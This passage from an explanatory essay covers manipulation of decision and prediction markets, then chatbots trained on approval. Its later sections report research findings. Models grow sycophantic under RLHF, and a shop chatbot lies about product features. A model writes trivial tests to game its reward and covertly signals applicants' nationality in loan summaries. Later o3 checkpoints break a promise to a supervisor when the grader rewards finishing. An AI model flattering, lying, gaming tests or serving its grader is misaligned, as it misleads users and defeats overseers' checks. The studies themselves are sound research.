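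Cancelling the other trades gives traders the same temptation as the engineer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecasts are a 67% chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader to arrive agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is only 33%. She is paid for how much she improves the previous forecast under the quadratic score. If she corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and she earns 0.22 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a 33% chance of profit instead of the 40% it would have had with wind.

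The lottery that keeps a single expert honest works here too, if the company sometimes invests in the option that looks worse and weights the payments by how likely each choice was. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, showed how to run such a market by trading securities, as on an exchange, while keeping the expected payments the same. They later simulated one in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), with learning programs as traders, each holding part of the information needed for a decision. But a futarchy that used this lottery would sometimes have to enact a policy that traders in its own market expected to be harmful.

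Profit shares are harder to use in ordinary markets. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when any expert might hold decisive information, no expert can be allowed to profit from the failure of the asker's project. That rules out short-selling, the usual way for traders to bet that something is overpriced. It also rules out paying experts according to how far they move the forecast. The solar trader was paid this way, and such payments are a large part of why people like prediction markets.

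### Does a price show what an option causes?

Even if every trader is honest, a conditional price shows what traders expect to find if the asker chooses an option, and that can differ from what the option would cause. Critics have raised this objection to futarchy for years. The blogger Dynomight revived it in 2025, calling it a fundamental flaw, and Hanson replied that it was a minor one.

One of Hanson's standard examples is a market on whether a company should dismiss its chief executive. Suppose the company is either sound or in trouble, and traders think these equally likely. A dismissal would add £10 to the share price either way:

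| | Share price if he stays | Share price if he goes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is sound | £100 | £110 |
| Company is in trouble | £60 | £70 |

The board knows whether the company is sound or in trouble, and traders expect it to dismiss him in 80% of cases if the company is in trouble but only 20% if it is sound, so a dismissal would be a sign of trouble. Shares conditional on his dismissal are worth 0.2 × £110 + 0.8 × £70 = £78, and shares conditional on his staying are worth 0.8 × £100 + 0.2 × £60 = £92. Both prices are correct forecasts. But if the board treated the difference between them as the effect of dismissing him, it would conclude that dismissal lowers the share price by £14, when it actually raises it by £10.

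Hanson answers that the distortion arises because the board knows something the traders don't. If the board publishes what it knows before the market closes, or lets insiders trade, the prices become £70 and £60 for a company in trouble, or £110 and £100 for a sound one. In both cases the difference is the true gain of £10. If the board promises to act on the prices alone, its private knowledge can't affect the decision.

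The objection doesn't disappear completely when the market decides, because traders can also have private knowledge. Imagine an oil company that will drill wherever the market price is higher. Site A has a 60% chance of oil. Site B has a 90% chance if the rock is porous and a 20% chance if it isn't, which are equally likely, so its overall chance is 55%. There is an even chance that some trader has surveyed site B. If she found poor rock, she will sell until the price collapses, the company will drill at A, and all trades on B will be cancelled. A trader who knows nothing can therefore ignore that case. Trades on B count only if the survey was good (a 25% chance) or nobody did one (50%), and the chance of oil in those cases is

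(0.25 × 90% + 0.5 × 55%) ÷ 0.75 = 67%.

Uninformed traders will pay up to 67p for a share in B that pays £1 if there is oil. If nobody surveyed the site and the price is still 67p at the close, the company will drill at B, although A is the better choice. If traders can watch the market until the last moment, they will notice that nobody has acted on a survey, and the price will fall to 55p. So the size of the flaw depends on how much traders know about each other's information when the company decides. Hanson's argument applies well to a busy market that closes just before the decision, while Dynomight's applies better to a thin market or to a decision-maker who acts on early prices.

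Evidential and causal theories give different answers here, much as they did in the case of the leaper at the chasm. Conditional prices give the evidential answer, which is how good it would be to learn that one had chosen an option. A board or a government usually wants the causal answer, which is how good the effects of choosing the option would be.

Random choice solves this problem as well. If the board decides a small share of cases by coin toss and settles only the trades made for those cases, a dismissal is no longer evidence about the company's health. The prices are then £90 if he goes and £80 if he stays, and the £10 difference is the actual effect of dismissing him. Hanson has recommended deciding a small fraction of cases at random for this reason. An oil company with hundreds of wells could do this, but a board would find it hard to explain to a capable chief executive that it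 had dismissed him because of a coin toss.

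## The prediction market whose traders can move the event

Traders in Hanson's decision markets can affect events because a company or government acts on the market prices. Most prediction markets aren't tied to a decision, but their traders can sometimes affect the events they bet on, and a bet gives them a reason to try.

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event has a 70% chance expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so she expects to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) show that even a cautious trader will buy at least a few contracts when the price is below her own probability, and will bet against the event when the price is above it. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down, until nobody expects to gain by moving it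 further. People then read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance.

On Manifold, the site that Rasooly and Rozzi studied, an automated dealer sets the price. In the simplest version of its rule, a dealer with Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts charges N/(Y + N) for a "yes", so with 100 of each the price is 50 cents. If a trader spends $10, the dealer adds 10 contracts of each kind to its stock, then gives the trader enough "yes" contracts to bring Y × N back to 10,000. The trader pays about 52 cents each for 19.1 contracts, and the price rises to 55 cents. If the dealer held ten times the stock, the same $10 would raise the price by only half a cent.

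Such prices can be good forecasts. On Manifold, events with a price near 40% have happened about 40% of the time. But a market, like a scoring rule, rewards honest forecasting only if the forecasters can't affect the event. They might affect it through the price, if people act on the price as the depositors acted on the newspaper's forecast. They might also interfere directly to make their contracts pay out, which works even if nobody looks at the price.

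### What a bet pays for interference

Suppose a trader holds n contracts that pay $1 each, and some act that costs him c would raise the event's probability by Δ. His expected gain from the act is

nΔ − c.

A programmer who holds 5,000 contracts that each pay $1 if her company's new product is late gains $500 on average by raising the chance of a delay by 10 percentage points. To profit this way, she needs some influence over the product and a large enough bet, but no private information. She also decides how many contracts to hold, whereas the newspaper set the size of the bank-run forecaster's stake when it chose a scoring formula.

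Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, analyze how much of this interference to expect in equilibrium and how it affects prices. The price can be accurate even when a trader interferes. If the chance of a delay is 30% without interference and 40% with it, traders who expect the programmer to interfere will bid the price up to 40 cents. She then has less reason to buy more contracts, but she still profits from a delay on those she already holds. Her managers see a correct forecast of 40% and can't tell that the market itself added ten of those percentage points.

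In 2009, Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied payment rules that never reward participants for harming whoever asked for the prediction. Such rules exist, but in the worst case their cost grows in proportion to the number of participants, because each participant who could do harm must be offered a reward that doing harm would reduce. An ordinary market can't do this, because whenever one trader gains from the product being on time, another gains from it being late.

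Interference can take almost no effort. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had been following bets on which words would come up during the call. He then read out several that hadn't, which decided those bets. There was no sign that he had bet on them himself, but someone in his position could have done so.

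A bettor can also change the record that settles a bet, without changing the event itself. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, used a map from the Institute for the Study of War to settle bets on whether Russia would capture particular Ukrainian towns. In November 2025 the institute confirmed that someone had edited the map without authorisation. The edit showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad around the time a bet on the town was due to settle, and it was gone by the next morning. The institute didn't say publicly who had made the edit or why.

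### Five-minute bets on bitcoin

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found a pattern across thousands of bets, whereas the episodes above could be isolated. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. The settlement price combines prices from many exchanges but stays very close to the price on Binance, the largest. Half the time, bitcoin moves by less than 0.07% in five minutes, so a small push to the price at the end can change which side wins.

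The researchers measured the imbalance between bitcoin purchases and sales on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window. Relative to the rest of the window, this imbalance was 50% larger after the launch than before. It rose most when the contract's price was between 40 and 60 cents, when a push was most likely to decide the bet. In those windows, the extra imbalance at the close was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

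About a tenth of the price move in a bet's last ten seconds also reversed in the next ten seconds, or about a quarter when the bet had been close to even. There was no such reversal before the launch. Traders who had learned something new about bitcoin's value would have moved the price more lastingly, but someone trying to win a five-minute bet needs the price to hold only until the bet settles.

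Dai and colleagues then took the tenth of windows with the largest final bursts of trading relative to their usual level, 1,613 in all, and labelled them manipulated. When traders gave one side at least a 90% chance just before the close, the other side won 1% of the time in normal windows and 34% of the time in manipulated windows where the burst went against the favourite.

A burst of selling lowers the price whatever the seller's motive, so these upsets alone don't prove intent. Dealers who had sold contracts might, for example, have been buying bitcoin to protect themselves against losses. But a contract that is almost certain to pay or not to pay hardly responds to small changes in bitcoin's price, so its seller has little to protect against. A dealer would also have bought gradually as the risk built up, but the trading came in a burst at the end.

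### Who gained and who paid

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profits of each account, or wallet. They classed 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators because each had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Together these wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months, or $5,096 per window. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional dealers $0.6 million. In the other windows, the 821 wallets roughly broke even.

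The $8.2 million figure is less certain than the reversals and upsets. The study chose wallets by their profits in these windows, so they were certain to have made money there, and traders who were merely lucky would also tend to break even elsewhere. The figure also leaves out fees and any losses on the bitcoin trades. Binance's records show the size and direction of trades but don't link them to Polymarket wallets, so the study can't show that the people who pushed the price were the ones who collected on the bets.

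### Longer bets and an averaged price

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts settled on the same kind of price but had almost none of the five-minute contracts' effect. They raised the imbalance in the last ten seconds by only 7%, and the researchers detected no reversal. A lack of money at stake doesn't explain the difference, because the fifteen-minute contracts were the most heavily traded of Polymarket's short cryptocurrency contracts for several months before the five-minute ones launched.

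The researchers' model shows why a longer bet is safer. Each round brings one order to buy or sell bitcoin, and orders tend to go in the direction of its true value. After an even number of rounds, a push can change the result only if buy and sell orders are exactly balanced. If 60% of orders go in that direction, the chance of an exact balance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 4% after fifty. In a long bet, a push of the same size still moves the price but rarely changes the result.

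In August 2026 Polymarket changed how it settles these contracts. Instead of a single price at the start and another at the end, it now compares averages, each taken over the preceding minute. A push in the last ten seconds moves a one-minute average by only a sixth as much as it moves the final price. This table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a large final burst of trading in its favour:

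| Chance traders gave the favourite | February–April, no burst | February–April, burst | August–October, no burst | August–October, burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The figures for the favourite's chance come from ten seconds before the close in the earlier period and from the start of the averaging minute in the later one. After the change, a burst no longer helped the less likely side, large bursts became rarer, and the reversals disappeared. Dai and colleagues found little evidence that traders had started spreading their pushes over the whole minute.

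They also followed 921 wallets classed as manipulators in the weeks just before the change. Their combined profit fell from $3,168 per manipulated window to $6. But traders selected for past luck would also have done worse later. The table is better evidence that averaging worked because it doesn't depend on selecting past winners.

### When people act on the price

The bitcoin traders didn't need anyone to believe Polymarket's prices, but *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) considers what happens when people do. Many donors may privately suspect that a candidate can't win, yet keep giving because they don't know whether others agree. If a well-known market shows the candidate's chances collapsing, each donor sees the figure and knows that the others can see it too. They may then all stop giving, which makes the collapse real. The figure could also help the candidate by alarming supporters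 into working harder.

Nechepurenko expects the strongest effects when many people see and trust the price, its movements last, and no other signal, such as a poll, contradicts it. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the price of a bet that Biden would withdraw from the presidential race rose from about 19% to 50% in roughly a day. Donors and party leaders could see the price rise, but they had also watched the debate, read the polls and talked to one another. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the market caused the panic, and leaves open how large any such effect was.

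The paper proposes an index to indicate when a price movement is likely to influence people. It multiplies three factors: how well the movement lasts, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely the trading is spread among traders. The price of a bet on Trump winning rose by 11 points after the debate but was only 2 points up four hours later, which gives an index of about 0.15. It also rose by 11 points after the attempt to assassinate him in July, but that rise lasted, which gives about 0.68. Nechepurenko predicts that the second movement had more influence, but doesn't measure what donors or journalists did after either movement. The estimates also assume a moderate spread of trading, because the data didn't include it. This is a serious gap, because one-sided trading can come from one rich trader trying to move the price as well as from broad agreement.

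The most influential market isn't necessarily the most accurate, so a journalist who quotes the best-known price may be passing on a worse forecast. Nechepurenko cites a comparison of markets on the 2024 elections, in which PredictIt, a small site that limited each trader's stake, pointed to the right outcome 93% of the time. The figure was 78% for Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and 67% for Polymarket, which the paper describes as the most widely cited of the three. The sites differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that limits on stakes improve accuracy.

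If people act on prices, someone could try to influence those people by moving a price and hoping it stays there. Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long such movements last on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly raised each market's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. Each bet they used to move a price cost at most about $2. Traders on the site used a currency that they could donate to charity but not convert back into cash.

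The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered prices. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In the half with more traders, a third of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17% in the other half. There was weaker evidence that prices also recovered faster when another forecasting site had published a probability for the same question. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that some traders treat the price itself as information, so a false price changes their beliefs. A follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars also found that prices recovered only partly, though it lasted just a week.

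These markets were small, averaging 27 traders each when the experiment began. Earlier studies of racetrack betting and election markets had found that manipulated prices recovered quickly, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effects of their own manipulations may have lasted because the trades were too small to look suspicious. The experiment shows that someone can cheaply distort a forecast for weeks, but because they measured only prices, it doesn't show that anyone acts on the distorted forecast.

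Fear of manipulation can also do harm. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) found that managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were trading. Suspecting manipulation led managers to worse decisions even when there was none.

### Many small traders and one large one

A market has one advantage over the newspaper's single forecaster if every trader is small relative to the market. Oesterheld and colleagues find that the equilibrium price is then close to a self-consistent forecast. In their bank example, suppose a contract pays $1 if there is a run, and depositors react to its price as they reacted to the newspaper. At a price of 30 cents the real chance of a run is 24.6%, so traders gain 5.4 cents on average by selling, and the price falls towards 10 cents. At a price of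 $1 the real chance is 94.6%, so selling again gains them 5.4 cents on average. The lone forecaster earned most by announcing that a run was certain, but a small trader has no reason to hold the price at $1, since her own trades hardly affect the price or the bank.

The price can still settle at either 10 or 90 cents, and a large trader can profit by moving it from one to the other. Suppose it stands at 10 cents and rises by a cent for every 1,000 contracts anyone buys. The trader buys 51,000 contracts for about $18,000, which raises the price to 61 cents. Above 60 cents, the real chance of a bank run exceeds the price, so other traders start buying and push the price to 90 cents. Her contracts are then worth about $46,000 on average. In practice she would need more money, because other traders would want to sell to her as the price rose. If she succeeds, the final price accurately forecasts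 the bank run, but her buying made the run likely.

Having many small traders also doesn't protect a market when someone can affect the event without going through the market's price. The bitcoin traders did this on another exchange, and the 821 wallets made up only about one in 300 of the wallets that traded the contract.

The same is true of any advisor who is rewarded for being right. Once the newspaper's forecaster has announced a 90% chance of a run, at £1,000 a point she earns £1,600 more if there is a run than if there is calm, so raising the actual chance of a run by 10 percentage points is worth £160 to her. If she can do that by telephoning a few large depositors, she has a reason to call them, even though her forecast was honest when she made it. She could still make those calls if the forecast were locked in a safe, where it couldn't frighten readers.

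Her accuracy record wouldn't reveal the calls either. A bitcoin trader who bought contracts for under 10 cents and won a third of the time would look like a gifted forecaster to anyone who saw only the bets. An asker therefore has to consider what an advisor can do besides answering. Polymarket kept paying traders for being right but reduced how much a last-minute push could affect the result, and an asker can often do the same. For example, it is safer to score a weather forecaster against the average of many thermometers across a city than against a single one that she could warm with her hand.

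## The chatbot trained on approval or on how things turned out

A forecaster who warms a thermometer with her hand interferes with the instrument used to score her. A chatbot can do much the same just by answering, because its training often scores answers by people's opinions of them, and the answers can influence those opinions. More than a billion people use chatbots each month, many for advice about work, health and relationships. Developers now also train chatbots on written principles and on tasks that a computer can check, but human feedback remains central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

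Rewarding approval is a narrow kind of outcome objective, because the reward depends on one effect of the answer, whether someone likes it, and not on what happens after the user acts on it.

### How approval becomes flattery

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before.

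Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic, which here means more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a user writes that she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Before this training, the chatbot agrees in 30% of its answers, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 60% of comparisons. Under the standard formula, the gap g between the two scores must satisfy

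1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ) = 0.6,

which makes g about 0.41. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βg), or 1.5^β, where β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. With β = 1, the chatbot agrees 39% of the time, and with β = 5 it agrees 76% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the harder push would have cut agreement to 5%.

A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the chatbot. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they haven't tested this.

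They did test how often reward models favour agreement. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a chatbot produced several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, producing more answers made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Harder training with these reward models would therefore make the chatbot worse on a large minority of questions, even though they usually scored corrections higher.

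The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring agreement back to 30%, though no lower. The correction requires someone to know which beliefs are false and a program to detect agreement even when it is only implied. In effect, it adds a small truth objective to a reward for approval, so it works best where the truth is easy to check.

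### What flattering advice does to people

Advice about a quarrel is harder to check than the name of a capital city. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models, on average, found the poster not at fault in 51% of them.

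In one of the experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or didn't. On seven-point scales, people with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship than the others did. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat and didn't check who later apologised. Still, a developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings would be rewarding advice that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

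Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for slower effects. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The chatbot users discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Those with the affirming chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, but reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers detected no difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory, but ratings collected at the end of each chat would not have shown it. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots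 without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one.

Records of ordinary use provide similar evidence. Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to look for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs or to let the chatbot make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

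A reward model may not favor the same answers as users' ratings, however. Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 invented prompts meant to draw out answers that take over users' judgments, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This didn't change the rate of such answers much. That is a better result than users' ratings would suggest, but it offers users little protection.

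### People who want a verdict

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, September 2026) examines what people ask for when they bring personal questions to chatbots. Users treat a chatbot as an oracle when they ask it to interpret, judge, decide or write for them on a personal matter that has no agreed right answer. "Oracle" here describes this kind of use, not a system that can only answer questions. For example, a user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is asking for a verdict, while one who asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair is asking for help in reaching one.

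For the study, 52 people donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and an AI model sorted the messages by what they asked for. Among each person's messages on personal questions, the odds that a message treated the chatbot as an oracle rose by about 40% a year. Such requests stayed level as a share of all messages, partly because people asked chatbots less often to write personal messages for them.

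The volunteers underestimated how much they used AI as an oracle. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common uses, they had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. After seeing their own records, 23 of the 52 volunteers said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said they intended to use it less as an oracle. All of them were regular users with long chat histories, so they may not be typical.

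A chatbot that challenges its users doesn't solve the problem. In the three-week trial, oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one.

A truth objective is hard to apply to verdicts. If someone asks whether to leave her job, no later observation will show that "yes" was true. If she asks what would probably follow from leaving and from staying, the chatbot can give her two conditional forecasts, and the one for the option she chooses can be checked against what happens. If she insists on a verdict, the developer has to score it by somebody's approval or by how her life went.

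### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues make the best case for scoring advice by how things turned out in *RLHS* (2025). They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice influences the guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by improving the result or by making the rater more optimistic about it.

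In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rater sees a result before giving a rating. Waiting for real results would be slow and could expose people to harm, so an AI model simulates what the user would do and what would follow. The simulator can work out the result without seeing the conversation, so a rosy description of a product can't make the product turn out better. The simulator may be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot can't influence those errors.

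That protection is incomplete. The chatbot can't make the simulator's errors larger, but if the simulator overrates one brand, training will still reward the chatbot for steering customers to that brand. The bank forecaster had a similar incentive to choose the announcement that scored best.

The main test was a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features and prices, while the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues define the customer's actual benefit as follows:

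- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest suitable television costs £400 and the customer pays £500 for another suitable one, the benefit is 0.8.

Researchers trained small language models as chatbots in a simulated shop, with a larger model playing the customer and rating the advice. With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose during training, but actual benefit fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, given after the customer saw how things turned out, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that no television met the 8K requirement.

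They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings fail. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought.

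A truth objective could have caught many of the same lies, since a program could have checked the chatbot's claims against the table. Hindsight helps more when every statement is true but the advice is poor, as when the chatbot describes an expensive television accurately and never mentions a cheaper one that would do. But it helps only if the rater finds out about the cheaper one. In the test with people, buyers learned only whether their purchase met the requirement, and customers who bought nothing got no further information. A chatbot that wrongly told a customer that nothing suited her would therefore not have been caught, like the engineer who argued against the sea wall.

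The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. On one set of tests, average accuracy on questions that tend to elicit made-up answers rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ones. A measure of sycophancy fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

### Whose good outcome, and when?

The shop had an agreed measure of success because Liang and colleagues wrote one. It treats a missing feature as worse than any overpayment, so it counts a customer who would gladly accept a 4K television at half the price as a failure. This matters little in a shop, but a quarrel affects someone besides the user. A user who has refused to apologise may feel a month later that the advice served her well, and nobody asks the friend she wronged to rate it. A developer who takes the friend into account must decide how much weight to give the friend's interests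 relative to the user's.

It also matters how long the consequences take to appear. A buyer can see a television's faults within a day, but leaving a job can look like a mistake after a month and a good decision after five years. Few developers can wait that long, and a simulator would have to predict five years of a stranger's life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when the consequences unfold in several stages.

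The most serious problem is that advice can change the person who later judges it. Liang and colleagues define a user's benefit by a fixed set of preferences that the conversation can't alter, but real users' preferences are less stable. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them, and conversations like theirs got a below-average share of thumbs-up. But the share was above average where users had adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's help. Some of these users had ended relationships or moved house because of their new beliefs, and most expressed no regret. Such cases were very rare, but a hindsight rating would be most misleading in them.

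A chatbot might agree with a man who wrongly suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him, and advise him to resign. A month later he could be out of work and still grateful for the warning, because he judges the result by the belief that the chatbot encouraged. A simulation could show him that there was no plot, but then the designers would be relying on their own view of the facts instead of his, and the reward would work only as well as a truth objective.

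Changes in what people want are harder to correct, because there may be no fact to check. If a chatbot is rewarded for a user's satisfaction, it can score as well by persuading her to expect less of her career as by helping her improve it. It could also gain by making the alternatives look worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the affirming chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of their lower satisfaction with those people. Nobody had trained the chatbot to cause this effect, but a reward based on how the chatbot compared with users' friends would favour it.

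### Approving the effects in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a middle course, in which the reward takes account of effects that an overseer can foresee but never of the effects that occur. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come later:

reward now + all later rewards.

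MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgment made at the time:

reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be.

The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why to expect those benefits. This reward still depends on predicted effects, unlike the reward in training that excludes effects altogether.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases from a description of the problem, and another model scored them for being valid and correct. It then wrote a program and was rewarded according to how many of those tests the program passed. This gave it an incentive to write tests that even a wrong program would pass. For example, if the task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers, the model can test it only on 3, 5 and 7, and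 a program that always answers "yes" will pass.

Suppose easy tests and thorough ones both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes all of the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so the test-writing step earns 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, and the system learns to write easy tests. Under MONA both earn 0.9, so the system gains nothing by making its next step easier.

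The results matched this reasoning. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and high measured rewards, but the programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better programs, even though both methods used the same scores and the overseer never had to notice the cheating.

A chatbot that advises someone for weeks has similar opportunities. If training added up her ratings over the whole period, a reply that made her more dependent today could earn credit for the easy approval she gave later. MONA would remove that credit, but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it would not prevent sycophancy within a single reply. The overseer needn't be the user, though. Someone who can check the table of televisions is harder to win over with flattery than the customer, but the chatbot would still be rewarded for persuading the overseer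 that its advice was good.

Farquhar and colleagues also use a loan experiment to argue against hindsight ratings. A model summarised each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, the rewarded decision always matched nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to covertly signal nationality in the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when a model judged the summary itself. When the approval was instead based on scoring a decision made by a frozen copy of the model, the covert signalling returned.

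Training on simulated results can therefore bring back the behaviour MONA is meant to prevent. But the loan experiment went wrong because its measure of a good result rewarded discrimination, and feedback based on hindsight carried that flaw into the summaries. In the shop, the measure was sound and the immediate judgments were poor. A developer has to decide whether the overseer's foresight or the measure of results is more reliable for the advice in question.

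Relying on an overseer's foresight also has a drawback, because the overseer would give no credit to a good move it didn't understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A cleverer overseer would help, but Farquhar and colleagues warn against simply handing the judgment to a prediction market. In the loan experiment, traders might spot the hidden nationality, predict a high reward and bid the price up, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still usually detect and correct cheating.

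### When the grader becomes the target

All these methods assume that a better reward will teach a chatbot to pursue what the reward is meant to measure. It may instead learn to pursue the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training.

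A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers made the grader and users disagree. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the copies' coding styles followed what the grader supposedly preferred, the model was serving the grader. Some documents replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or with European law.

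On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party the grader disagreed with. Their preferences between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it could finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set swapped the two.

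| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when the documents said honesty would be rewarded. A developer who tested both versions only under those conditions would have picked the late one, even though its honesty depended more on the grader. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report. The study used unreleased versions of an older model, so its percentages don't describe any chatbot people use now.

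The result matters for every reward in this section. A model that pursues the grader's judgment will flatter a rater who likes flattery, tell a fact-checker what the fact-checker believes, and give an overseer the plan the overseer expects to work. Hindsight ratings would make it more useful where the rater can see how its advice turned out, but would give it no reason to care about outcomes the rater will never see. High scores can't rule out that a model is pursuing the grader's judgment, which is the problem Wei Dai noticed with oracles.

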